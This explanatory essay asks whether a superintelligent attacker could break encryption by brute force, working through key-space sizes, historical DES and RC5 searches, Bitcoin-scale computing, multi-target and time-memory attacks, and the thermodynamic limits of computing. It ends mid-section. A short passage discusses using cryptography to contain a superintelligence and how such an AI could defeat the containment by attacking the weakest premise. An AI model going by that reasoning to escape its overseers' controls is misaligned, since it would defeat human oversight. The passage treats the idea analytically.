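# Could a superintelligence break encryption by brute force? Key length, the physical limits of computation, and P versus NP

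## Keys, ciphers and the argument that brute force must fail

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right secret key can read it. Banks, hospitals, governments and messaging apps depend on it. An eavesdropper who copies a scrambled message can always try one key after another until something readable comes out, which cryptographers call brute force or exhaustive key search. Many people believe that a long key has too many possible values for any attacker to try them all. People have extended this view to artificial intelligence, saying that even a superintelligence could not break good encryption by brute force. By superintelligence they mean an attacker that reasons better than any human in every field and commands as much computing power as physics permits.

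The claim that brute force must fail is true for keys that are long enough. It is harder to say how reassuring this is, because a superintelligence could also try many other attacks.

### What a cipher does

Cryptographers call the readable message the plaintext and its scrambled form the ciphertext. A cipher is the procedure that turns one into the other and back. One simple cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The key is the size of the shift, so with a key of three, HELLO becomes KHOOR. This cipher is symmetric, meaning that the same secret key encrypts and decrypts, so both parties need a copy. It is very easy to break because an attacker has only 25 shifts to try.

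Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs made this a rule for military ciphers in 1883, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". The assumption is realistic because ciphers run on millions of machines that anyone can buy and take apart. Replacing a leaked key is also easier than replacing every device that uses a leaked design. The rule makes even more sense against a superintelligence, which could presumably work out a hidden design from far less evidence than a human would need.

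The standard symmetric cipher today is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selected it in 2000 after a public competition. NIST published the full specification in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). AES works on blocks of 128 bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1), and each key determines one way of reshuffling all the possible blocks. To decrypt, the receiver reverses the reshuffle.

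AES encrypts data by repeating a scrambling step called a round. Each round replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, shifts the rows of a four-by-four grid of bytes, mixes the bytes within each column (except in the last round), and combines the result with a round key derived from the main key. AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key, and 14 with a 256-bit key. When NIST (2023) updated the AES standard after more than twenty years, it rewrote much of the text but did not change the algorithm.

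To use a symmetric cipher, two people who have never met need a way to share a key without an eavesdropper getting it too. Public-key encryption solves this problem. The receiver generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private, and only the private key can undo what the public key encrypts. RSA and the newer ML-KEM are examples. Programs typically use such a method once, at the start of a conversation, to agree on a random symmetric key, and then encrypt the conversation with a cipher like AES. With RSA, the sender can pick an AES key at random and send it encrypted under the receiver's public key. An attacker who could undo the public-key step would get the AES key without having to search for it.

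### How many keys there are

Each bit of a symmetric key can be 0 or 1, so n bits give 2^n possible keys. One more bit doubles the number, and ten more multiply it by about a thousand. A longer key requires little extra computation from the defender. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 adds four rounds per block and multiplies the number of keys by 2^128.

An attacker rarely has to try every key. If all keys are equally likely, the order of the search makes no difference, and an attacker finds an n-bit key about halfway through on average, after roughly 2^(n-1) trials. The chance of success grows in proportion to the number of keys tried. Someone who managed 2^100 trials against a 128-bit key, an enormous effort, would succeed with a probability of 2^-28, or about one in 270 million. Brute force is never strictly impossible, because even the first guess could be right.

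The searcher also has to recognise the right key, which is usually easy because a wrong key produces gibberish. A key test (the work of checking one candidate) therefore takes little more than one decryption. With 256-bit keys, a single AES block isn't enough to identify the right one, because about 2^128 different keys will turn a given plaintext block into the same ciphertext block, but comparing three blocks almost certainly is. The exception is the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Trying all its keys produces every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was sent.

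A 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard that AES replaced, has about 72 quadrillion (7.2 × 10^16) possible values. If all eight billion people on Earth tried one key per second, they would find the right one in 52 days on average. NIST gave the number of possible 128-bit keys as about 340 undecillion (3.4 × 10^38) when it announced AES. The same search would then take about 7 × 10^20 years on average, some fifty billion times the age of the universe. The number of 256-bit keys, 1.2 × 10^77, is roughly a thousandth of the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

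On a cryptography mailing list, someone asked about a hypothetical computer that performs a septillion (10^24) operations per second. A contributor who signed as Ben replied that it would take about nine million years just to count to 2^128, and that a million such computers would need nine years.

A better-known illustration comes from Jon Callas, then chief technology officer of the encryption company PGP, in an email that the programming blog Coding Horror reprinted. Callas, who credited the idea to another cryptographer, Burt Kaliski, described a computer the size of a grain of sand that could test a key in the time light takes to cross the grain. If these computers covered the whole Earth to a height of one metre, he wrote, they would find a 128-bit key in 1,000 years on average.

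The figure is wrong, and by a lot. A reader in the comments on Coding Horror's *Brute Force Key Attacks Are for Dummies* (2006) redid the sum with grains one millimetre across and got about 1,000 seconds. The reader was right:

- The layer has a volume of 5.1 × 10^14 cubic metres, which is room for 5.1 × 10^23 grains.
- Light crosses a millimetre in 3.3 × 10^-12 seconds, so each grain tests 3 × 10^11 keys per second, and all of them together test 1.5 × 10^35.
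- An average search takes 2^127, or 1.7 × 10^38, trials. At that rate it lasts about 1,100 seconds, a little under nineteen minutes.

To get Callas's 1,000 years, the grains would have to be about seven centimetres across, roughly the size of a baseball.

Callas's practical point still holds after the correction, since no government has anything like the planet-sized computer he imagined. But a superintelligent adversary, by definition, has whatever physics permits, and against that attacker his example gives a 128-bit key much less margin than he intended. A longer key easily restores the margin, because the same computer would need about 10^34 years to find a 256-bit key.

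### The argument and its premises

The argument that a long key defeats any attacker runs as follows.

1. **Random key.** Every one of the 2^n possible keys was equally likely, and the attacker knows nothing that favours some of them over others.
2. **No shortcut attack.** Nobody can exploit the structure of the cipher to find the key with less work than brute force.
3. **Bounded number of trials.** Physics caps the number of key tests that any attacker can carry out, and the cap lies far below 2^(n-1).
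4. **No other way to the plaintext.** The attacker cannot steal the key, read the message before encryption or after decryption, or persuade someone to hand it over.

Therefore the attacker will not read the message, barring a stroke of luck too improbable to plan for.

The argument is valid, but its premises are different kinds of claims, and someone could be certain of one while knowing little about another. Whether a key is random depends on the device that generated it. The cap on trials depends on physics, and it is the premise that a defender can most reliably secure by lengthening the key.

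The claim that no shortcut exists is a mathematical conjecture. Nobody has proved it for AES, and NIST has committed to re-evaluating the standard if anyone finds a mathematical weakness. A cipher can have a huge number of keys and still have a shortcut. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a secret table has about 4 × 10^26 possible tables, equivalent to an 88-bit key. That is far too many to try by hand, yet puzzle-solvers break this cipher with pencil and paper by counting which letters occur most often.

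Callas was more careful than many who repeat his illustration to allow for other ways of getting the plaintext. He called modern systems essentially unbreakable "particularly if an adversary is restricted to intercepts", meaning ciphertext picked up in transit. The blog post *How big is 2^{128}?* (2009), which dates the email thread to 2006, reports that he considered password-guessing a much more credible attack. Passwords often protect keys, and an attacker who guesses the password gets the key, however long it is. By Callas's account, two thirds of people use a password related to a pet or a loved one.

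### What a superintelligence would have more of

A superintelligent attacker might have more computing power than human attackers, better mathematical ideas, and more skill at bypassing the cipher. People who say that a superintelligence could or could not break encryption often fail to distinguish between these advantages.

More computing power lets an attacker test more keys. Intelligence helps to a limited extent, because a better engineer can build faster machines that use less energy. But the search itself takes no insight, and a defender can cancel a millionfold speed-up by adding twenty bits to the key. The physical argument applies only to this capacity to test keys, which has the same upper limit however intelligent the attacker is.

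Mathematical ideas would help the adversary find shortcut attacks. No law of physics forbids a trick that recovers AES keys in an hour on a laptop, but human cryptanalysts have looked for one for a quarter of a century without success. Their failure is good evidence about what humans can find, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could. AI systems have already begun to find attacks of their own.

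Attackers can also bypass the cipher. After arguing against brute force, Coding Horror lists easier attacks: software that secretly takes over a machine, programs that record keystrokes, tricks played on people, and theft of the private key file, followed by an attack on its password. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the view that computational limits will keep AI weak, uses documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to show how much human attackers already achieve this way. According to the essay, the agency's methods include intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping private fibre-optic links, and introducing back doors into otherwise secure software. None of these methods requires a mathematical breakthrough, and the essay concludes that the hardness of the underlying mathematical problems is often one of the least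 important factors in a system's security.

The NSA examples show what a large agency can do to the targets it picks, but they do not establish that a sufficiently cunning attacker could obtain every key. A key on an offline machine in a guarded room is harder to obtain than one on a phone. Still, if human spies with access to some of the world's largest computers prefer to bypass the cipher, a more capable attacker is unlikely to spend its effort trying keys one by one.

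### How the argument entered discussions of AI

Some people cite breaking encryption by brute force as an example of something that no amount of intelligence can achieve. In a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one user listed three limits that even an extremely powerful "brain" would run into: the speed of light, intractable problems, and the physical limits of computation. For the third, the commenter cited Bremermann's limit, a cap on how fast a given mass can compute, and estimated that a machine as large as the Earth would need 10^72 years to find a 512-bit key. The commenter concluded that even an Earth-sized AI "would not manage to break modern human encryption by brute-force".

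The figure for 512 bits is about right, but it doesn't apply to "modern human encryption", because AES keys stop at 256 bits. Halving the key length from 512 bits divides the number of keys by 2^256. At the same limit, if testing a key takes one operation, the Earth-sized computer would run through every 256-bit key in about two and a half minutes. Nobody knows how to build a machine anywhere near that limit, so this is no threat to AES in practice. But the commenter was claiming something about what physics allows, and at the limit the commenter chose, the claim is true of 512-bit keys but not of the keys people use.

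Others see the argument as a way to control a superintelligence. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, argued that the visible universe could not search through every 500-bit key, and called this good news for anyone who wants to design infrastructure that will still constrain future superintelligences. This use of the argument requires much more than the LessWrong comment's, which needed only the failure of brute force to show that intelligence has limits. A cryptographic lock can be relied on to contain a superintelligence only if all four premises hold for as long as the lock is in use, and the superintelligence can attack whichever premise is weakest.

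## Trying every key on real machines

To search for an AES key, an attacker needs some ciphertext and some knowledge of the plaintext behind it. That knowledge is usually easy to get, because files and network messages tend to start in predictable ways. Microsoft Word documents, for example, begin with a long fixed header. An attacker who holds a block of plaintext along with its ciphertext has what cryptographers call known plaintext, and can test AES-128 keys as follows:

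1. Pick a candidate key, for example by counting upwards from zero.
2. Expand the candidate into round keys. AES-128 needs 11, one for each round and one to mix in before the first. An ordinary user does this once per key, but a searcher has to do it again for every candidate. It takes 40 byte substitutions, on top of 160 for the encryption itself.
3. Encrypt the known plaintext block under the candidate.
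4. Compare the result with the real ciphertext. If they differ, go back to step 1.
5. If they match, try the candidate on a second block. Among all 2^128 keys, about one wrong key will match the first block by chance.

No trial depends on the result of any other, so the attacker can give each machine its own range of keys. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda considers a 64-bit key and a processor that tests one key every five nanoseconds. A single processor would need nearly 3,000 years to try every key, while 65,536 processors would do the same total work in 16 days. Quantum search loses much of its advantage when divided among machines like this, as a later section explains.

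### How the searcher recognises the right key

Known plaintext is convenient but not essential. An attacker who knows only that the message is in English can decrypt it with each candidate key and check whether the result looks like English. This works if the ciphertext is long enough that only one sensible decryption is likely to remain. Shannon worked out this minimum length, which he called the unicity distance, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

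A wrong key turns the ciphertext into what looks like random bytes. English text stored at one byte per letter carries only about 1.2 bits of information per byte, and the other 6.8 bits are redundant. The chance that n random bytes look like English is therefore about 2^(-6.8n). With a K-bit key, the attacker should expect about 2^(K - 6.8n) wrong keys to produce believable English, and this number drops below one when n exceeds K/6.8. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, gives this threshold as 8.2 bytes for DES and about 19 bytes for a 128-bit key. For a 256-bit key, the formula gives 38 bytes.

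A single 8-byte block of DES ciphertext is just short of the unicity distance, the length needed to identify the key, so about three wrong keys will also decrypt it to something like English. A second block eliminates them. With AES-128, about 600,000 wrong keys will decrypt one 16-byte block to plausible text, but essentially none will do so for two blocks.

When the plaintext has less redundancy, an attacker needs more ciphertext to recognize the right key. Schneier estimates that a compressed file encrypted with a 256-bit key would need about 105 bytes. If the plaintext is itself a random key, it has no redundancy, and the attacker can't identify the right key by looking at the decryption. This rarely protects anyone in practice. The attacker can try the decrypted key on whatever it encrypts, and many modern systems attach an authentication tag, a short value that the receiver uses to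 detect tampering. The tag lets the attacker check a candidate key even if the plaintext is random.

### Why a one-time pad survives any search

With a one-time pad, the ciphertext never becomes long enough. A message of n bytes has a key of 8n bits, so the unicity distance for English is 8n/6.8, or about 1.18n bytes, which is always longer than the message.

Suppose, for example, that the sender shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount set by the corresponding letter of a random key (A means no shift, B means one place, and so on). An eavesdropper intercepts QCPCTP. There are 26^6, or about 309 million, possible keys, and a laptop can try them all quickly. The key QJWCRF decrypts the message to ATTACK, and NYKYGM decrypts it to DEFEND. Every other six-letter string also turns up exactly once, and since all the keys were equally likely, the ciphertext gives no reason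 to prefer one result over another.

A faster computer only produces the same useless list sooner. A superintelligence might still guess from other evidence that an attack was coming, but it would learn from the intercept only that somebody sent six letters. Few people use one-time pads, because the two sides must first share a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send.

AES gives up this guarantee in exchange for short keys. Once a message is longer than the unicity distance, the ciphertext contains enough information to determine the key, and the only obstacle to finding it is the amount of computation required.

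### The searches people have completed

In the 1990s the company RSA ran public contests to find DES keys, and volunteers won the early rounds by pooling their computers over the internet. The share of keys they had to try depended on luck. Whitfield Diffie (1998), a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, reported that the first winners found their key after trying 25% of the possibilities, while the next winners had to try 85%, which took 39 days.

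The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, then built a machine to search for DES keys. US officials had claimed that decrypting one DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers several months, and EFF wanted to prove them wrong. The machine was an ordinary PC attached to a large array of custom chips. According to O'Reilly, which published EFF's book on the project, each chip held 24 search engines, and each engine tested 2.5 million keys per second. Rambus, a chip company, reports that more than 37,000 engines were running at the end, together testing 92 billion keys per second. The engines applied a rough test for plausible plaintext, and the PC applied a stricter test to the keys that passed.

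In July 1998 the machine found the contest key after 56 hours. The decrypted message was "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". EFF said the machine cost less than $250,000 and tested more than 88 billion keys per second. At that speed, 56 hours is enough to try about a quarter of all DES keys. EFF was lucky too, since an average search would have taken 4.7 days.

Six months later, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the machine ran alongside distributed.net, a volunteer network of nearly 100,000 PCs. Together they reached 245 billion keys per second and found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

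Distributed.net also searched for a 64-bit key to RC5, a cipher that allows keys of different lengths. At its peak, the search tested 270 billion keys per second, slightly faster than the record DES search. But a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as DES's 56-bit key, and the search took 1,757 days. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002) reports that 331,252 people took part and tested 15.8 billion billion keys, about 85% of the total. A PC in Tokyo returned the winning key on 14 July 2002, but because of a faulty script, nobody noticed for almost a month.

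The network then moved on to a 72-bit RC5 key. Its page on the contests, *Project RC5*, lists that search as still in progress. At the peak speed of the 64-bit search, trying every 72-bit key would take about 550 years.

### The largest computing effort of 2026

Bitcoin mining, a brute-force search that people do for money, is a better guide than hobbyists' PCs to what a determined attacker could do now. Miners feed slightly different versions of a block of transactions into SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into an unpredictable-looking 256-bit number. They keep trying until the number falls below a target. Each attempt applies SHA-256 twice.

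Nobody counts these attempts directly, but the network's difficulty setting gives a good estimate. *What Is Hash Rate?* explains that at difficulty D a block takes about D × 2^32 attempts on average, and that the target is one block every 600 seconds. The difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). That works out to 1.04 × 10^21 attempts per second, or 2^94.7 per year. Rounding up to 2^95 slightly favours the attacker.

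At this speed, the 64-bit search that took distributed.net nearly five years would take less than 0.02 seconds, and the unfinished 72-bit search would take less than five seconds.

Bitcoin mining chips can only compute SHA-256, so they could not test AES keys. The comparison assumes that someone spent a similar amount of money on chips that could. Testing an AES-128 key takes roughly a seventh or an eighth as many elementary logic operations as two rounds of SHA-256 hashing, so the real figure might be closer to 2^98. The three-bit difference has little effect on the conclusions below.

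AI clusters are far slower at this work. Suppose a cluster has a million AI chips, each performing 10^13 ordinary integer operations per second. (The chips are much faster at multiplying matrices, but that helps little with AES.) If a key test takes about a thousand operations, the cluster tests 10^16 keys per second, or 2^78 per year. By this rough estimate, it is about 100,000 times slower than the Bitcoin network, mostly because the network uses specialised chips. Van Son (2018), in *Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks*, warns that people often judge a cipher's strength by how long an office computer would need to break it, when custom chips can be far more efficient. An AI searching for keys would do better to have such chips made than to use the hardware it runs on.

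### How long 80, 128 and 256 bits would take

The table gives the average time to find a key at a constant 2^95 trials per year, and at a rate that starts there and doubles every year.

| Key length | Constant capacity | Capacity doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 29 microseconds | the same |
| 64 bits | 7 milliseconds | the same |
| 80 bits | 8 minutes | the same |
| 128 bits | 4.3 billion years | 32 years |
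| 256 bits | 1.5 × 10^48 years | 160 years |

Finding a 128-bit key takes 2^127 trials on average. At 2^95 trials a year, that is 2^32 years, or 4.3 billion. Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026) gives about 9 billion years for the same attack with the whole Bitcoin network, which is the time to try every key rather than half of them.

Doubling the number of trials each year shortens the search because most of the trials happen in the later years. After t years the attacker has made 2^95 × (2^t - 1) trials in total, which reaches the 128-bit target of 2^127 when t is about 32. For a 256-bit key the target is 2^255, and t is about 160. With this doubling, each extra bit of key adds only one year to the search instead of doubling its length.

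Thirty-two years of doubling is a lot to assume, but there is a rough precedent. The Bitcoin network of November 2026 makes about 12 billion times as many attempts per second as EFF's machine did in 1998, which is more than 33 doublings in 28 years. But much of that growth came from spending. EFF had a budget of $250,000, while mining is a worldwide industry. Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) cites an estimate that the capacity displaced by large miners' move into AI was alone worth about $1.5 billion in hardware. Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for another thirty years.

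Recent figures also don't support the idea that capacity doubles every year by itself. In late November 2026 the network's hash rate was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021, according to data that *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026) attributes to the analytics firm Glassnode. The price of bitcoin had dropped, and miners were switching off machines that no longer earned enough to cover their electricity. A superintelligent attacker would still need electricity and factories, even if it didn't care about the price of bitcoin.

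The figure of 160 years for a 256-bit key is much less plausible, because it assumes that capacity grows by a factor of 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48. If the attacker achieved this by building more of today's machines, and if all the mining machines in the world weighed only one tonne (they weigh far more), the new ones would weigh as much as hundreds of millions of galaxies like the Milky Way. Almost all the growth would have to come from better machines, and physics limits how much better they can get. The next section works out these limits, including the Landauer limit on the heat that a computer must give off when it erases information.

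### Attacking many keys at once

So far the attacker has wanted one particular key. An attacker who will accept any key from a large collection can succeed with much less work, even if the cipher has no flaw.

Suppose that D people have each encrypted the same known block under their own random key. An attacker who stores all D ciphertexts in a table can test each candidate key against every target with one encryption and one lookup. The first success comes after about 2^n/(D + 1) trials on average, so finding one key among a million targets takes roughly half a million times fewer trials than finding the key of a single target.

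With a trillion targets (about 2^40) and 128-bit keys, the attacker needs about 2^88 trials. At 2^95 trials per year, that takes less than three days.

This figure is alarming for a key length that would otherwise take billions of years to search, but the attack has practical obstacles. Although the table is small, about 18 terabytes, the attacker has to consult it for each trial, some 10^21 times per second, and a lookup in a large memory takes much more work than one AES encryption. The attacker also can't choose which of the trillion keys to find.

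The attack depends mainly on everyone having encrypted the same block. In the modes of operation that most internet protocols use, AES encrypts a counter together with a nonce, a value that should never repeat under the same key, and the sender combines the output with the message. If connections use different nonces, AES encrypts a different block for each, and one trial encryption no longer tests a key against all of them. Valsorda says that TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, has a large margin against multi-target attacks when it uses AES-128, because of how it handles nonces.

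Where a system lacks this protection, longer keys make up for it. An attacker with 2^40 targets gains 40 bits, so finding any one of their 256-bit keys still takes about 2^216 trials.

### Trading memory for time

An attacker can also do most of the computation in advance. In 1980 Martin Hellman, who had invented public-key cryptography with Diffie, described how to search a cipher's keys once, store a compressed record of the search, and use it to find later keys much faster.

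The attacker chooses a plaintext block that future targets are likely to encrypt, and encrypts it under an arbitrary key. The attacker then turns the resulting ciphertext into another key by a fixed rule, encrypts the same block under that key, and repeats the process for t steps. The attacker stores only the first and last keys in the resulting chain.

Later, the attacker intercepts that block encrypted under an unknown key. The attacker applies the same rule to the ciphertext to get a key, then continues the chain from that key until it reaches one of the stored last keys. The attacker then recomputes that stored chain from its start. If the unknown key is in the chain, it comes just before the intercepted ciphertext.

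Chains that happen to reach the same key merge, and from then on they duplicate each other's work. To limit the waste, Hellman used t separate tables of m chains each, with a different rule for each table, and chose m and t so that mt² equals N, the number of possible keys. The method then has three costs:

- The preparation takes N encryptions, as much as a full brute-force search.
- The tables hold M = mt chains.
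- Finding a key takes T = t² encryptions.

Together these give Hellman's formula, TM² = N². Doubling the memory divides the search time by four. A common choice is to set T and M equal, which makes both N^(2/3).

For DES, N^(2/3) is about 1.7 × 10^11. At 16 bytes per chain, the tables take up less than three terabytes and fit on a single disk. EFF's machine could have done the preparation in nine and a half days. After that, each search would have needed only two seconds of encryption, plus lookup time, instead of 4.7 days. Because some chains merge, the tables cover only a little over half of the keys.

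For AES-128, the same choice requires 2^85.3 stored chains and 2^85.3 encryptions. An attacker with the capacity of the Bitcoin network could do those encryptions in about eleven hours. But the tables would fill about 1.6 × 10^15 one-terabyte disks, around 200,000 for every person on Earth, and preparing them would take 8.6 billion years. Smaller tables don't solve the problem, because the formula gives a search shorter than brute force only if M is greater than the square root of N, which for AES-128 means more than 2^64 chains.

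The trade-off can therefore reduce the work of repeating a search only if the first search is feasible. This is why it has been most useful against passwords, where the attacker can often work through the likely choices in advance.

An attacker who has many targets and needs only one of them can combine the two methods. With D targets, tables covering N/D of the keys will probably include at least one target's key, so a trillion targets cut the preparation for AES-128 from 2^128 encryptions to about 2^88. As before, all the targets have to encrypt the same block, and here the attacker has to know that block before building the tables. If each sender uses a fresh, unpredictable nonce, the attacker can't build useful tables in advance.

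## How many keys physics lets a non-quantum machine try

### The heat that a search gives off

Every computer turns the electricity it uses into heat. Engineers have cut the heat per operation for decades, but in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, however well the computer is designed.

The reason is that the laws of physics never merge two distinct states of the world into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0, two possible states of the memory become one, so the distinction between them has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. Charles Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, calls this in a sense a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics. The surroundings gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.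 At temperature T, that normally means at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is called the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites a 2012 experiment by Bérut and colleagues that verified the principle.

The energy a search needs depends on how many bits the machine erases for each key. In the preprint *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026), the physicist Ralf Riedinger counts only the erasures from stepping through the keys. A binary counter flips two bits per step on average, because the last bit changes every time, the one before it every second time, and so on. On average, one of the two flips is a reset from 1 to 0, so the machine erases one bit per key even if testing the key erases none.

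- **128 bits at 300 K.** 2^128 erasures give off 9.8 × 10^17 joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours. Thirty-one power stations of one gigawatt each would produce that in a year.
- **256 bits at 2.7 K.** This is the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space. Running colder doesn't help, because a refrigerator would use up the savings. 2^256 erasures give off 3 × 10^54 joules, which is the energy in the entire mass of 17 million Suns.

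These figures are for trying every key, and an average search needs half as much.

A real key test erases far more than one bit. Testing an AES-128 key takes 200 byte substitutions, and each takes roughly a hundred logic gates. If every gate erases about one bit, the test erases about 20,000 bits, and the 128-bit search needs 2 × 10^22 joules. The Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in about 31 hours.

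### Why 128 bits depend on engineering

No law of physics puts 10^18 or even 10^22 joules out of reach. Riedinger considers a 65-megawatt data centre that runs for five years at room temperature. At one erasure per key, it would have about a 1% chance of finding a 128-bit key. Today's chips use vastly more energy per key, so nobody could do this now, but a superintelligent adversary doesn't have to use them.

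Hal Finney (2009), in *Ultimate limits to computation*, reposted a design for a brute-force key-breaking machine that he had sketched on a mailing list in 2004. It used a processor that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed, a cube 400 nanometres across that runs a billion instructions per second on 60 nanowatts. Assuming about a thousand instructions per key test, Finney calculated that 10^25 of these processors would break a 128-bit key in four months and fit in a cube 220 metres across.

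The machine would draw 6 × 10^17 watts, about four times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Finney therefore proposed spreading the processors across an enormous disk of solar collectors in space. He thought robots could build it from asteroids within 50 years if nanotechnology worked.

He rounded the search down from 3.5 × 10^41 instructions to 10^41. At the unrounded figure, the machine would need thirteen months to try every key, and about half that on average to find the right one. Nobody has built Drexler's processor, but the design uses 20 million times the Landauer limit for one erasure per key, so the limit does not rule it out. A 128-bit key is safe from this machine because engineers cannot build it.

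### Schneier's star and supernova

The best-known version of the energy argument is a passage by Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. He imagined an ideal computer at the temperature of space that does nothing except count, and asked how far it could get:

- The Sun's output for one year would take a 187-bit counter through all its values.
- A shell around the Sun that captured everything for 32 years would power a count to 2^192.
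- A typical supernova, if the machine could use all its energy, would exhaust a 219-bit counter.

Schneier used kT per bit instead of kT ln 2, and 3.2 K as the temperature of space instead of 2.7 K. With both corrected, a year of sunlight is enough to exhaust a 188-bit counter, and 32 years is enough for a 193-bit one. For the supernova, his own figures give 220 bits, not 219, and the corrected constants give 221. Including the neutrinos, which he left out and which carry about a hundred times as much energy as the rest of the explosion, raises the total to 227 bits. Exhausting a 256-bit counter would still take 300 million supernovae.

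These corrections barely affect his conclusion, but Schneier's assumption that recording a bit always takes energy is a more serious problem. He presented his figures as the most that thermodynamics allows, whatever the technology. He wrote that brute force against 256-bit keys would fail until computers are "built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space". In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd traces a similar assumption to John von Neumann, who speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2. Lloyd reports that this turned out to be false. Only operations that lose information must dissipate this energy, and a key search can avoid almost all of them.

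### Searching without erasing

An operation loses information if different inputs lead to the same output. An AND gate does this, because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. A NOT gate doesn't, since anyone who sees the output can work out the input.

The Toffoli gate does the work of AND without the loss. It takes three bits and flips the third if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which pass through unchanged. Applying the gate again undoes it. In 1973 Bennett showed that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation. A reversible key search could work as follows:

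1. Encrypt the known plaintext under the candidate key with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Compare the result with the real ciphertext, and flip a flag bit if they match.
3. If the flag is still 0, run the encryption backwards. This returns the working memory to zeros without erasing anything.
4. Add one to the candidate and repeat. This step is reversible too, because subtracting one undoes it.

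The machine now erases nothing between keys, but it still has to clear its memory at the start. Riedinger calculates that it must erase at least two bits for every bit of key. For a 256-bit key at 2.7 K, that takes about 10^-20 joules, while a machine that erases one bit for each key it tries would need the mass-energy of 17 million Suns.

Some critics of this physics hold that any real device must dissipate at least kT ln 2 on every operation, reversible or not, which would make Schneier's limit correct after all. Bennett answers with explicit models of machines whose heat per step falls towards zero as they run more slowly. Other critics argue that even erasure need not dissipate energy, in which case ordinary computers would have no energy limit either. Bennett replies that their examples contain a hidden irreversible step. The argument continues, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the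 Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the entropy increase to measurement.

Engineers have built electronic circuits from reversible logic, and Lloyd reports that they dissipate considerably less energy than conventional ones. But reducing the energy use of a search this way would have other drawbacks.

### What reversible computing costs

The main drawback is lower speed. In one of Bennett's designs, called a Brownian computer, random thermal motion moves the machine backwards and forwards through its computation. It makes progress only if something pushes it forward, and a weaker push wastes less energy but makes progress slower. Perlner and Liu (2017), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms*, estimate that running G gates one after another in time t takes at least hG/4t of energy per gate, where h is Planck's constant. They describe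 the argument as somewhat heuristic.

An attacker can slow each processor down and use more of them. If p processors share N keys, and each test takes g gates in d successive layers, the estimate gives a total energy of

E ≈ h g d N² / (4 p t).

Doubling the number of processors or the time halves the energy. Perlner and Liu assume that testing a key takes about 3 million gates in 100,000 layers and 1,000 bits of memory. With those values, a reversible version of Finney's machine could try every 128-bit key in the same thirteen months using 5 × 10^14 watts, about 0.3% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This further weakens the case for 128-bit keys.

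A 256-bit key is far harder to find, because the energy needed grows with the square of the number of keys. If the attacker had five billion years and all the energy the Sun will radiate in that time, the search would need 7 × 10^70 processors by the same formula. Even at one atom per bit of memory, building them would take the atoms of nearly 10^17 Suns.

Perlner and Liu also describe a search that uses much less energy because the machine wanders among the keys at random, with nothing pushing it forward. This slows the search only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, because a key search consists of a huge number of short paths that the machine can take in any order. One long calculation would slow down far more, since wandering to the end of a path of a million steps takes about a million million steps. The machine spends energy on setting up its memory and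 reading out the answer, and the total grows in proportion to N/t instead of N².

For a 256-bit key, this formula gives roughly 10^41 joules over five billion years, less than 1% of what the Sun will radiate in that time. The estimate leaves out logarithmic factors that could multiply it by 10,000 or more, and the memory would still need as many atoms as thousands of Suns contain. Even with those factors, the energy is many orders of magnitude below the well-known figure of 3 × 10^54 joules for 256 bits. That figure is therefore a limit on machines that erase information as they compute. A cleverer design could use less energy, but it would need enormous amounts of hardware and time.

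Correcting errors also takes energy. A machine that makes an error has to detect and correct it, which means erasing the record of what went wrong. Lloyd puts the energy needed at kT ln 2 for each erroneous bit. At 3 million gate operations per test, a 256-bit search takes 3.5 × 10^83 operations. If the Sun's remaining output powered the corrections at 2.7 K, the machine could make at most about one error in every 10^17 operations. Perlner and Liu argue that energy barriers can suppress errors, and that the barriers need to grow only logarithmically with the length of the computation. They don't extend this argument to "ballistic" machines, which coast without barriers like frictionless billiard balls, because small errors would build up.

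### Waiting for a colder universe

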